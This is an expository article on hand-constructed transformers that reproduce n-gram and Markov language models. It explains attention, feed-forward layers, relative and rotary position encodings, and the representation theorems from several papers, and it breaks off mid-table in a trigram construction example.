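# Hand-Constructed Transformers That Reproduce Statistical Models, and What They Show About Attention

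## What a hand-built transformer is and what it has to reproduce

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and computes an output at every position. In a language model, the output is a probability distribution over the next symbol. Nearly all large language models are transformers whose weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) come from training. The weights start random, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts them in small steps until the network predicts a large body of text well.

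For a small enough task, a person can write down every weight of a transformer directly instead of training it. A *construction* is a choice of all the weights, together with a proof or a check that the resulting network computes a stated function. Theorists use constructions to find out what transformers can compute and at what size. Other people build them to learn how the parts work, since every number in such a network has a known purpose. Software can also write the weights. The compiler Tracr turns programs into transformer weights, and *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that language models now set weights too.

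Svete and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that a language model is by definition a probability distribution over strings. Much of the older theory treats a transformer as a device that accepts or rejects strings, and they object that this discards the probabilities. On that view, the question is which distributions a transformer can reproduce, and simple classical statistical models are the obvious place to start.

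### The parts a builder works with

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard building blocks from a scattered literature and gives the weights for each. The definitions below come from that paper, lightly simplified.

The network first turns each symbol into a vector, called its embedding. Builders usually pick one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. In an alphabet of three symbols, a becomes (1, 0, 0), b becomes (0, 1, 0) and c becomes (0, 0, 1). The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ, so it shows whether two symbols match. A position encoding adds information about order. Without it, a single attention head treats the earlier symbols as an unordered collection.

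Each position keeps one vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. Builders divide the vector into labelled slots. Some hold the current symbol, some hold the position, and some start at zero. Each layer writes only into slots that are still zero. Yang and colleagues liken this to a straight-line program, in which each line sets one variable once and later lines can read any variable already set.

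**Attention.** This is the only part that moves information between positions. A head has three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, which turn the vector xᵢ at position i into a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

The score of position j for position i is a scaled dot product, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that no prediction can draw on the symbols it is meant to predict:

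sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head returns the weighted average of the values:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ),  output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

So a head can only average values. If W_Q and W_K are zero, every score is zero and the head returns the plain mean of the values so far. If the value is also 1 at every a and 0 elsewhere, the output is the share of a's in the sequence so far. This share doesn't determine the count, because three a's in four symbols and six in eight both give 0.75.

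To pick out one position instead of averaging over many, a builder makes its score much larger than the others. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the first weight to about 0.9999. This multiplier is the *logit scale*. As it grows, softmax approaches *hard attention*, in which the highest-scoring position gets all the weight, or positions tied for the highest score share it equally.

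**The feed-forward layer.** This layer acts on one position at a time and cannot reach any other:

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁ x + b₁) + b₂,  where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The feed-forward layer can compute logical functions that averaging cannot. For instance, ReLU(x + y − 1) is the AND of two bits, which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues show that a single feed-forward layer can compute any function of m bits exactly, though the simplest construction takes 2ᵐ hidden units, one for each possible input. Minimum, maximum and if-then-else on bounded values are also exact. Multiplying two stored numbers is only approximate and needs a smoother function than ReLU. A comparison such as "is x greater than zero?" fails in a narrow band around the threshold, because a ReLU network is continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1.

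Practical transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from each vector, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps training stable but makes building a transformer by hand harder, because it turns exact zeros and ones into other numbers. Many constructions leave it out. Another option is to store every value next to its negative, which makes the mean zero. If the shift is also set to zero, normalisation can only rescale the vector. A few constructions use this rescaling as part of their computation.

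In the output layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one number per symbol, and a softmax turns those numbers into probabilities.

### A first example: continuing "aab" by hand

vgel.me's *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes a transformer whose only task is to continue the string aabaabaab… Its author set the weights over an evening. The architecture follows OpenAI's GPT-2 but leaves out layer normalisation and the feed-forward layer, and keeps only one attention head.

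In the string aabaab…, an a can precede either symbol, so the network needs the last two symbols to predict the next: b follows aa, and a follows ab or ba. The string ababab… would have been too easy because the current symbol alone determines the next one. The network accepts up to five symbols, so its attention head must ignore as many as three. Its vectors have eight slots: five for the position, two for the symbol and one for scratch work. Only 26 of the network's 344 parameters, including biases, are nonzero.

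| Matrix (name in the code) | Job |
|---|---|
| Token embedding (wte) | Writes a 1 into slot 6 for a, or into slot 7 for b |
| Position embedding (wpe) | Writes a 1 into one of slots 1 to 5 |
| Query part of c_attn | Puts 1024 in the entries for the current and the previous position |
| Key part of c_attn | Copies the position slots |
| Value part of c_attn | Turns a into +1 and b into −1, in slot 8 |
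| Output projection (c_proj) | Turns the head's average into a large number in slot 6 or slot 7 |
| Token embedding again, transposed | Reads slots 6 and 7 as the scores for a and b |

Take the input aabaa. At position 5 the query has 1024 in the entries for positions 4 and 5, and each key has a 1 in the entry for its own position. Positions 4 and 5 therefore score 1024/√8, about 362, and the others score 0. After the softmax, positions 4 and 5 get half the weight each, and each remaining position gets less than 10⁻¹⁵⁷, far too little to affect the prediction. The same happens one row up and two rows up:

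| Position | Symbol | Positions with weight | Average of the values | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 1 | b |
| 2 | a | 1, 2 | ½ + ½ = 1 | b |
| 3 | b | 2, 3 | ½ − ½ = 0 | a |
| 4 | a | 3, 4 | −½ + ½ = 0 | a |
| 5 | a | 4, 5 | ½ + ½ = 1 | b |

The first row is a guess, since either symbol could follow a single *a*. In the other rows, the plus and minus signs do what a feed-forward layer would normally do. Two equal *a*'s add up to 1, and an *a* and a *b* cancel.

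The output projection then adds 1024 − 1024m to the slot for a and 1024m to the slot for b, where m is the average. The factor of 1024 has to be large because the token embedding's 1 is still in the residual stream and favours repeating the current symbol. At position 5 the final scores are 1 for a and 1024 for b, so the softmax gives b a probability of 1, to within rounding.

The author tested the network on the string aab repeated ten times, and it predicted the next symbol correctly in all 27 unambiguous cases. The network also recovers from input that breaks the pattern, such as bbbbb. The average is then −1, so the slot for a gets 2048 and the slot for b gets −1024. The network therefore outputs a, and it returns to the pattern two symbols later.

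According to vgel.me, the transformer uses about 4,000 floating-point operations per symbol to write aab, while assembly code needs only eight instructions. The transformer is also limited to five positions, because its query matrix specifies "current and previous" separately for each one. A relative position encoding replaces these separate entries with one rule about distance.

### Markov chains and n-gram models

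The rule behind aab is a very simple case of a Markov chain. In a Markov chain of order k, the probability of the next symbol depends on the last k symbols and on nothing earlier:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xₜ)

The aab rule has order 2, and all its probabilities are 0 or 1.

In linguistics, a Markov chain of order n − 1 is called an n-gram model. It predicts each symbol from the n − 1 symbols before it. A bigram model (n = 2) conditions on one symbol, and a trigram model (n = 3) on two. The first symbols of a string have too little history, so the string is usually padded at the front with n − 1 copies of a start symbol. An end symbol lets the model stop.

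*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy bigram model with three words and made-up probabilities, laid out as a table with one row for each history and one column for each possible next symbol. In the row for "large", the next word is "language" with probability 0.4, "models" with 0.2 and "large" again with 0.1, and the string ends with probability 0.3.

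The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its steps, including the ending. A string opens with "large" with probability 0.4, "language" follows "large" with probability 0.4, "models" follows "language" with probability 0.4, and a string ends after "models" with probability 0.5. So "large language models" has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.032, and "large large large" has probability 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0012.

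The table grows quickly with n, because an alphabet of S symbols has Sⁿ⁻¹ full-length histories, each with its own row. A construction that stores the table of a trigram model over a vocabulary of 50,000 would have to hold 2.5 billion rows.

### Two different targets

"A transformer that computes a Markov chain" can mean two things, and they call for quite different weights.

One target is a *stored model*, whose probabilities are fixed before anyone builds the network and are contained in its weights. These probabilities can come from anywhere, but they usually come from counts in a training corpus. The estimate for a symbol is the number of times it followed a given history, divided by the number of times that history occurred. When the network runs, it only has to work out which row of the probability table applies. The aab network implements a stored model.

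The other target is an *in-context estimator*. Here the weights contain no probabilities at all. They contain a procedure for estimating probabilities from the sequence in front of the network. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, define the standard version, the conditional k-gram:

P̂ₖ(x | x₁, …, xₜ) = Σᵢ 1[xᵢ = x, xᵢ₋₁ = xₜ, …, xᵢ₋ₖ = xₜ₋ₖ₊₁] / Σᵢ 1[xᵢ₋₁ = xₜ, …, xᵢ₋ₖ = xₜ₋ₖ₊₁]

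Both sums run over i from k + 1 to t, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. In words: find every earlier place where the last k symbols occurred, and see how often x came next. If there is no such place, the formula divides by zero and the estimate is undefined. (The k in this name counts the symbols in the history, whereas the n in "n-gram" counts the history plus the predicted symbol. The literature is not tidy about this.)

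When k = 1 and the sequence is abacaba, the last symbol is a. The three earlier a's were followed by b, c and b, so the estimate is 2/3 for b and 1/3 for c. For the sequence acacaba, the estimate is 1/3 for b and 2/3 for c. A stored bigram model would give the same estimates for both sequences because both end in a.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) sets up a task in which only the second kind of network can do well, because every sequence comes from a freshly drawn Markov chain and no fixed table is right for all of them. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of a symbol's probability of coming next is a smoothed version of the count, (k + 1)/(N + S), where k is the number of times that symbol has followed the current one, N is the number of transitions out of the current one, and S is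 the number of symbols. After abacaba, with three symbols, the estimates for the next symbol are 1/2 for b, 1/3 for c and 1/6 for a. The formula also gives an estimate when N is zero.

The choice of target affects the last step of the network. An estimator that averages one-hot vectors already outputs probabilities, and a final softmax would distort them, turning (0, 2/3, 1/3) into roughly (0.23, 0.45, 0.32). Rajaraman and colleagues therefore replace the final softmax with a ReLU in their theoretical results, although trained language models normally end in a softmax.

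### What it means to represent a model

Papers on hand-built transformers say that a transformer "represents" a model, but they use the word in at least three senses, and a reader who doesn't notice which one applies can think a theorem is stronger than it is.

The strictest sense of "reproduce" is exact equality, which Svete and Cotterell call *weak equivalence*. Two language models are weakly equivalent if they give every string, of any length, the same probability. Svete and Cotterell prove that every n-gram model has a weakly equivalent transformer, but the transformer uses hard or sparse attention, both of which can give a position a weight of exactly zero. Softmax gives every position some weight, and the small weights on irrelevant positions can add up over a long string. They therefore leave softmax transformers out of the theorem, but conjecture that these can approximate language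 models whose average string length is finite. Exact results also exist for estimators. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) lists a transformer by Zhou and others that carries out context-tree weighting, a method for Markov chains whose relevant history varies in length, with no error.

In a weaker sense, a transformer represents a statistical model if its output approaches the model's in a limit. The two-layer construction of Edelman and colleagues multiplies the attention scores by a constant c, and its output approaches the bigram frequencies as c goes to infinity. This argument does not give a single network with finite weights that matches them exactly. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that in a closely related two-layer construction, when the scaling constant is finite, the head also gives some weight to positions whose context matches only part of the history, so its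 output blends estimates from longer and shorter contexts. This blend is a respectable estimator, close to a classical smoothing method, but it differs from the conditional k-gram.

The third sense gives a bound on the error, usually for all inputs up to some length T. Yang and colleagues quote a lemma that shows why the length matters. Suppose one position should get all the weight, and its score exceeds every other by at least γ. Then the softmax weights differ from the hard-attention weights, in total absolute difference, by at most

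2n e^(−γ)

where n is the number of positions. With a gap of 10 and 100 positions, the bound is about 0.009. With the same weights and 100,000 positions it is about 9, which guarantees nothing, since two sets of weights can never differ by more than 2. The builder has to raise the logit scale as the maximum length grows, though only slowly: a gap of log(8T) keeps the bound at 1/4, which comes to about 9 for a thousand positions and 16 for a million.

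If the head is retrieving a bit, a feed-forward layer can remove an error of 1/4 by rounding the result to 0 or 1, which makes the retrieval exact for every input up to length T. An estimated probability is harder to correct by rounding because it can be any of many fractions, so the error normally stays in the output. Rajaraman and colleagues put this error at order 1/T for several of their constructions when the network's numerical precision, in bits, is proportional to log T.

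In all of these senses, a construction shows that suitable weights exist. It doesn't show whether gradient descent, starting from random weights and guided only by training loss, would find them. Svete and Cotterell say explicitly that they do not expect models in practice to use their mechanisms, and *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) studies learning as a separate question.

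## How relative position encodings make a head look back a fixed distance

Unlike the aab network, a construction that works for sequences of any length needs a head that fetches the symbol k steps back from every position. The distance k is called the *lag*, and a head with lag 1 is a *previous-token head*. The two-layer estimators of Edelman and colleagues and of Rajaraman and colleagues both begin with one.

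### Why the symbols alone are not enough

If a head in the first layer has no position information, each key depends only on the symbol, so copies of the same symbol have the same key and get the same weight. To look back one position in the string aab, the head at position 3 must put all its weight on the a at position 2. But the a at position 1 has the same score, so position 2 can get at most half the weight. In a string of 1,000 a's, the last position gives each one a weight of 1/1,000, whatever W_Q and W_K are. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated symbols in this way to prove that a head without position encoding cannot form a previous-token pattern.

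Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, proves the broader result that reordering the input of a transformer with no position signal only reorders its outputs in the same way. The proof assumes that every position can attend to every other. Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself while the last can attend to all of them, and this difference carries some information about order.

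### A score that depends only on the lag

Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, made attention depend on the distance between two symbols instead of on their absolute positions. On English-to-German translation this beat absolute position vectors by 1.3 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, and on English-to-French by 0.3. In this style of encoding, each lag has one vector r that the head adds to the key and another vector r′ that it adds to the value:

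sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · (kⱼ + rᵢ₋ⱼ),  output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (vⱼ + r′ᵢ₋ⱼ)

(From here on the logit scale absorbs the factor 1/√d.)

Rajaraman and colleagues build their previous-token head from such key vectors. Stripped of scale factors, it works like this. Every embedding has a slot that always holds 1, and W_Q and W_K read only that slot. The query is therefore 1 at every position, whatever the symbol. The lag vector adds −1 to the key at every lag except lag 1, where it adds nothing. So the key is 1 at lag 1 and 0 everywhere else, and after multiplication by a logit scale c the score is

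sᵢⱼ = c if i − j = 1, and 0 otherwise

The value matrix copies the one-hot symbol into an empty slot. Here is the head at position 4 of abca, with c = 10:

| Position | Symbol | Lag | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 3 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | b | 2 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | c | 1 | 10 | 0.99986 |
| 4 | a | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 |

The output is almost exactly the one-hot vector for c. Position 4 now holds its own symbol, a, in one slot and the previous symbol, c, in another, so later layers can treat the two as the pair ca. The weights are not specific to position 4, so the same head also copies the previous symbol at position 40.

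The first position in a sequence has no previous symbol, so a head for lag 1 puts all its weight on the current symbol and copies that instead. At each of the first k positions, a head for lag k returns a plain average of the symbols so far, including the current one. Padding the front of the sequence with start symbols, as n-gram models do, removes the problem.

In the general definition of their architecture, Rajaraman and colleagues write the query as W_Q xⱼ, with the key's index. It should be W_Q xᵢ, for the current position, which is how their proofs use it. The mistake would not affect an implementation of the previous-token head, because every query there is 1. It would break a head that compares symbols, because the current symbol would have no influence on where the head looks.

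### How large the bias has to be

The lemma quoted by Yang and colleagues already implies that the score gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length. For a previous-token head, the exact figure is easy to work out. If lag 1 has score c and N other positions have score 0, the weight on lag 1 is

e^c / (e^c + N)

For 99.9% of the weight with 999 other positions, e^c must equal 999 × 999 = 998,001, which makes c about 13.8. In general, a target weight w needs c = ln N + ln(w/(1 − w)):

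| Other positions | c for 99.9% of the weight |
|---|---|
| 9 | 9.1 |
| 999 | 13.8 |
| 999,999 | 20.7 |

Keeping the same attention weight on lag 1 requires raising its score advantage, c, by 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. If c stays at 13.8 and there are a million other positions, the weight on lag 1 falls to about a half.

There are two ways around this. The first relies on rounding in computer arithmetic. Softmax code usually subtracts the highest score from every score before taking exponentials, and the exponential of a sufficiently negative number rounds to exactly 0. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens when a score is about 104 below the highest, so a bias of 104 gives lag 1 all the weight, however long the sequence is.

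The other way is to use a penalty that keeps growing with the lag. Suppose the mask also hides the current position, and lag s gets the score −ms. Each step back then multiplies the weight by e^(−m), so the sum of the unnormalized weights stays bounded however long the sequence is. Lag 1 always gets at least 1 − e^(−m) of the total weight, so a slope of m = 6.9 gives it about 99.9% whether the sequence has a thousand positions or a million. A score that depends only on the lag therefore makes a head independent of length only if the weights on distant lags also shrink toward zero or the arithmetic rounds them to zero.

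### Graded patterns

A head can also spread its attention over several lags. For instance, it averages the current and previous symbols if lags 0 and 1 have equal scores. A lag whose score is ln 3 higher than another's gets three times the weight. Rajaraman and colleagues use this to give lag i a weight proportional to 3ⁱ for i from 1 to k. They set the score at lag i to i·ln 3 and give every lag outside this window a large penalty. For k = 3, the weights are 3/39, 9/39 and 27/39, or about 0.077, 0.231 and 0.692, so the oldest symbol in the window counts the most.

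If the three previous symbols were a, b, c, in that order, the output is (0.692, 0.231, 0.077). If they were c, b, a, it is (0.077, 0.231, 0.692). A plain average gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in both cases. One head can therefore encode an ordered history in one vector, and the paper's most compact construction for long histories depends on this.

The printed proof multiplies all the scores by one constant κ and lets κ go to infinity. Taken literally, this destroys the pattern of weights, because lag 3 gets all the weight in the limit when k = 3. Even at κ = 2, the weights are proportional to 9ⁱ, or about 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89. The proof is easily repaired by keeping the slope at ln 3 and increasing only the penalty on lags outside the window.

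The same construction also shows how value vectors can signal whether enough earlier symbols exist. The value vector at lag i stores 3ⁱ in a spare slot, so the head's average in that slot depends on which lags exist. For k = 3, the average is (9 + 81 + 729)/39 = 21 with at least three earlier symbols, 7.5 with two, and 3 with one. A later layer can use this average to detect whether a full history is available and ignore positions where it is not.

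### Encodings used in language models

The encodings in common use give up some of the flexibility of hand-chosen lag vectors for fewer parameters or less computation. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, write most of them as a bias added to the ordinary score. T5, a language model from Google, learns one bias per lag, up to a threshold beyond which all lags share the same bias. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a multiple of the lag. A logarithmic bias subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of the lag, which gives the weights a power-law decay. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates the queries and keys instead of adding a bias.

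| Encoding | Score sᵢⱼ | Lag patterns one head can produce | Lag patterns it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag vectors | qᵢ · (kⱼ + rᵢ₋ⱼ) | Any, and a different one for each current symbol | Any that separate lags sharing a vector |
| T5 | qᵢ · kⱼ + bᵢ₋ⱼ | Any, up to the threshold | Any that separate lags beyond the threshold |
| ALiBi | qᵢ · kⱼ − m(i − j) | Steady geometric decay | A peak at lag 1 or later |
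| Logarithmic | qᵢ · kⱼ − p ln(i − j), for j < i | Power-law decay | A peak at lag 2 or later |
| RoPE | qᵢ · R(j − i) kⱼ | A peak at any chosen lag | A peak that stays sharp at unlimited length |

The entries for the three biases assume that all symbols have the same content score, as in a string of identical symbols.

ALiBi's entry is bad news for a previous-token head. The current position always outscores the one before it. In a long sequence lag 1 can have at most a quarter of the weight, and it reaches that when each step back halves the weight. The network as a whole can still recover the previous symbol, because the residual stream already contains the current one. With a slope of 4.6, each step back divides the weight by 100, and the head returns

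0.99 × current + 0.0099 × previous + 0.000099 × the one before + …

Subtracting 0.99 times the current symbol from the head's output and dividing by 0.0099 gives the previous symbol plus an error of about 1%. The division also multiplies any rounding error by about 100.

Wang and E (2024), in *Understanding the Expressive Power and Mechanisms of Transformer for Sequence Modeling*, turn this sort of cancellation into a general theorem. They show that one layer can approximate any reasonably smooth function of the symbols at a fixed set of lags, a class that includes n-gram models. The heads need no queries or keys, only a linear or logarithmic position bias. Each head contributes one decaying curve, and the curves combine to approximate a spike at the wanted lag. The feed-forward layer then approximates the function of the symbols retrieved from those lags.

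Longer lags need more heads. For a lag of T, the error bound contains T^1.01 with the logarithmic bias and e^(0.01T) with the linear one. These are about 105 and 2.7 at T = 100, and about 1,070 and 22,000 at T = 1,000. Leaving constants aside, the logarithmic bias has the better guarantee only beyond a lag of about 650. Both are upper bounds, so a better construction with linear biases might need far fewer heads. A T5-style table with an entry for lag 1,000 needs only one head to look back that far.

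### Rotary encoding

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in the plane. At position i, it rotates the mth arrow by the angle gₘ·i. The speeds are gₘ = base^(−2(m−1)/d), where the base is usually 10,000, so they run from 1 radian per position down to about 1/10,000. Rotating two arrows by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so position affects the dot product only through the difference between the two rotations, which depends on the lag.

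Barbero and colleagues use this to build a previous-token head. All keys are the same vector, and the query is that vector turned back by one step. If each pair has length √C, the score is

sᵢⱼ = C Σₘ cos(gₘ(i − j − 1))

Every cosine is 1 at lag 1, and at least some are smaller at any other lag. For any fixed maximum length, a large enough C therefore concentrates the head's attention on lag 1 as sharply as desired. Turning the query back by k steps moves the peak to lag k. Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, also has heads of this kind, including a previous-token head in the first layer. These heads rely mostly on the fastest rotations.

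That a head can use RoPE to look back a fixed distance contradicts a common account that RoPE's purpose is to make attention fade with distance. Barbero and colleagues show that the fading appears when queries and keys are constant vectors that are already aligned. For random Gaussian vectors, the expected attention score is zero at every distance.

The cosines also explain why the head breaks at long range. Take only the fastest pair, with g = 1:

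| Lag | cos(lag − 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.96 |
| 45 | 0.99984 |
| 711 | 0.999999998 |

Lag 45 is hard to distinguish from lag 1 because the 44 radians between them are almost exactly seven full turns. Separating their scores by 13.8 requires a scale C of about 88,000. At lag 711 the cosine rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so no scale can separate it from lag 1. Adding pairs that rotate at other speeds helps a great deal. A second pair with speed g = 0.1 has a cosine of −0.31 at both lag 45 and lag 711, and a head in Gemma 7B has 128 pairs.

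Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) make this limit precise in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*. They define a head's certified range as the greatest length at which the target lag's score still exceeds every other lag's by enough for the softmax to round the other weights to zero. Within that range, a RoPE head retrieves the symbol at lag k exactly. For any length and any finite set of lags, some choice of angle, scale and precision works, but they do not guarantee that a single choice works for all lengths.

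If the rotations repeat after a fixed number of positions, a head cannot use rotation alone to tell apart lags that differ by that number. With a period of 10, for example, lags 1 and 11 produce identical rotations. Jerad and colleagues prove that such transformers recognise exactly the languages definable in a logic whose formulas can refer to something that occurred earlier and to a position's remainder after division by a fixed number m. These include the language made up of ab, abab, ababab and so on at every length, but not the language of strings that contain ab somewhere, because that requires a step to the neighbouring position.

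RoPE doesn't remove the need for depth. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) describes a family of languages, one for each depth k. A fixed-precision transformer with k + 1 layers can recognise the kth language without any position encoding, but one with k layers cannot recognise it even with RoPE, at least when the angles are rational multiples of a full turn.

**Matching content at long range.** Unlike heads that look back a fixed distance, heads that search for a matching symbol, such as induction heads, should count a match equally at any distance. Rotation interferes with this. Barbero and colleagues prove that, for a head with one rotating pair, some other position in a long enough sequence rotates into alignment and takes weight from the target. Slower rotation delays this until the sequence is longer. With the usual base, the slowest pair makes about two turns over 128,000 positions. Llama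 3, which has a context of that length, uses a base of 500,000, so its slowest pair makes about 4% of one turn.

*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a lower bound on the base for a given context length. With a base below this bound, a model can still predict text well but lose the ability to retrieve information from far back. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) adds bounds that depend on depth and numerical precision. But according to *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026), when rotation is slow, a shift of one position changes the score so little that the head cannot separate neighbouring positions, which hurts tasks that require finding the item just before or after a target.

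A builder can avoid the conflict by rotating some pairs for position and leaving others unrotated for content. Jerad and colleagues use this split in their proofs and recommend it for trained models too. Barbero and colleagues tried a version of it on models with 2 billion parameters. Leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 4.463 to 4.441 on one dataset and made almost no difference on the other. These gains are small and the context was only 8,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about long contexts.

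### Whether a head needs a relative encoding

It doesn't. Absolute position encodings can produce the same scores, and a builder has several options.

With one-hot positions, as in the aab network, W_Q can shift the 1 from slot i to slot i − 1, but this requires one entry per position.

With sinusoidal encodings, which are absolute, position i contributes the pair (cos gi, sin gi) to the residual stream. A fixed rotation inside W_Q turns the query's pair back by one step, so its dot product with the key's pair is cos(g(i − 1 − j)), the same score that RoPE gives. Jerad and colleagues prove that the periodic versions of the two encodings recognise the same languages, although in their experiments training produced a solution with RoPE but not with sinusoidal encodings.

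It is also possible to store each position as a plain number, together with its square. The query and key can then form the score

c(2(i − 1)j − j²) = −c(j − (i − 1))² + c(i − 1)²

The last term is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining score peaks at j = i − 1 and falls off quadratically on both sides. A scale of 7.6 puts 99.9% of the weight on lag 1 at any sequence length. The drawback is that this needs high numerical precision, because a sequence of 1,000 symbols already involves squares of up to a million.

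Even a transformer with no position encoding can make a head look back a fixed distance. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a causal mask and a start token are enough for the first layer to recover absolute positions. A head attends evenly to every token so far, with a value of 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere. At position t, counting the start token as position 1, the head returns 1/t, and the feed-forward layer converts this into t. From the second layer on, the attention score can be the sum of a content term and a term that depends only on the lag.

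This is consistent with the impossibility proof for repeated symbols, which applies where two copies of a symbol have the same vector. After the first layer, they no longer do. The method requires an extra layer and precise arithmetic, because 1/t changes by only about one millionth between positions 999 and 1,000. Barbero and colleagues also object that the conversion from 1/t to t relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that an accurate enough feed-forward layer exists but not that its size is practical. Still, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models without position encodings and found that their attention patterns resembled those of T5-style models more than those of models with absolute encodings or RoPE.

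Relative encodings make constructions simpler. The builder states one rule that holds at every position, the first layer can apply it, and the residual stream needs no slots for position numbers. If the pattern is local and the influence of distant lags fades, the same weights also work at every length. Adding an absolute encoding may help little in practice. Shaw and colleagues found that combining the two brought no further improvement in translation.

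### What a purely relative network cannot represent

Luo and colleagues prove that transformers whose only position information is a relative term inside the softmax cannot approximate every continuous function from sequences to sequences, no matter how deep or wide they are. Transformers with absolute encodings can approximate all of these functions when the sequence length is fixed.

Their counterexample is a function that ignores its input and always returns (2M, 0, …, 0). When the network receives n identical symbols, each position takes a weighted average of identical values. Since the weights sum to 1, the average is that same value whatever the weights are. The feed-forward layer treats every position alike, so all n positions hold the same vector after the first layer and, by the same argument, after every later one. The network can therefore only return the same constant at every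 position. For n = 4 and M = 1, the target is (2, 0, 0, 0), the best constant is 0.5, and the squared error is 2.25 + 3 × 0.25 = 3. The error grows without bound as M increases.

A causal mask doesn't let the network distinguish positions in a string of identical symbols, because an average over fewer identical values is still the same value. A start token does, because the symbols are then no longer all identical. Value vectors that depend on the lag, which the theorem doesn't cover, also work, because the slot containing 21, 7.5 and 3 changes with position even when the symbols are identical. Luo and colleagues propose a related remedy, which is to multiply each attention weight, after the softmax, by a learned number for its lag. The weights then no longer have to sum to 1, and the transformer can approximate any continuous function on sequences of a fixed length.

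For n-gram models, the limitation matters only at the first few positions, where the history is still incomplete. In aaaa, for example, a purely relative network without a start symbol cannot distinguish the first a, which has no predecessor, from the second, which has one. Once the history is complete, every position in a string of identical symbols should get the same prediction, because n-gram predictions don't depend on position numbers.

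## Storing a known n-gram model in the weights

The aab network stores one trigram model, in which every probability is 0 or 1. Svete and Cotterell show how to store any n-gram model, whatever its probabilities. Their main construction uses one layer with n − 1 hard-attention heads.

Each head attends to the position at its own fixed lag and copies the symbol there into its own slot, so that together the slots hold the last n − 1 symbols in order. The feed-forward layer identifies this history using one neuron for every possible history. Each neuron computes the AND of the n − 1 bits that are all 1 for its history by adding them, subtracting n − 2 and applying a ReLU. The neuron for the current history outputs 1, and the others output 0. The output matrix has one column per history, which contains the logarithms of that history's next-symbol probabilities. Multiplying the matrix by the neurons'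 outputs selects the current history's column, and the final softmax turns the logarithms back into probabilities.

The network predicts the next symbol from the position of the latest one, so the history it needs is at lags 0 to n − 2. The heads in the printed proof instead fetch lags 1 to n − 1, which misses the latest symbol and includes one that is too old. Numbering the heads from 0 fixes this. The head for lag 0 is unnecessary because the residual stream already holds the latest symbol, so a trigram model needs only one head.

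Svete and Cotterell use absolute positions to make a head attend to the token h positions back. They encode position t as the unit vector (√(1/t), √(1 − 1/t)). The query holds the vector for t and the key at position j holds the vector for j + h, so their dot product reaches 1 only at j = t − h. With h = 1, the query at position 4 gives positions 1 to 4 scores of 0.966, 0.996, 1 and 0.998. Hard attention puts all the weight on position 3, however small its margin over the next-highest score. At position 100 the margin is only about 0.00000012, and a softmax would need a logit scale of about 55 million to give the right position 1,000 times the weight of its neighbour. A relative position encoding avoids this problem because it can set the margin directly.

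### A trigram model over two symbols

Take the alphabet {a, b} and leave out start and end symbols for now. A trigram model then has four histories and needs four probabilities, one for a after each history. These are made up:

| History | P(a) | P(b) | Neuron | Output column (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.1 | 0.9 | ReLU(a₁ + a₀ − 1) | −2.303, −0.105 |
| ab | 0.7 | 0.3 | ReLU(a₁ + b₀ − 1) | −0.357, −1.204 |
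| ba | 0.4 | 0.6 | ReLU(b₁ + a₀ − 1) | −0.916, −0.511 |
| bb | 0.8 | 0.2 | ReLU(b₁ + b₀ − 1) | −0.223, −1.609 |

The subscript is the lag, so a₁ is 1 if the previous symbol is a, and b₀ is 1 if the current symbol is b. Two heads supply these bits. With relative encodings, their scores are:

| Head | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 and beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
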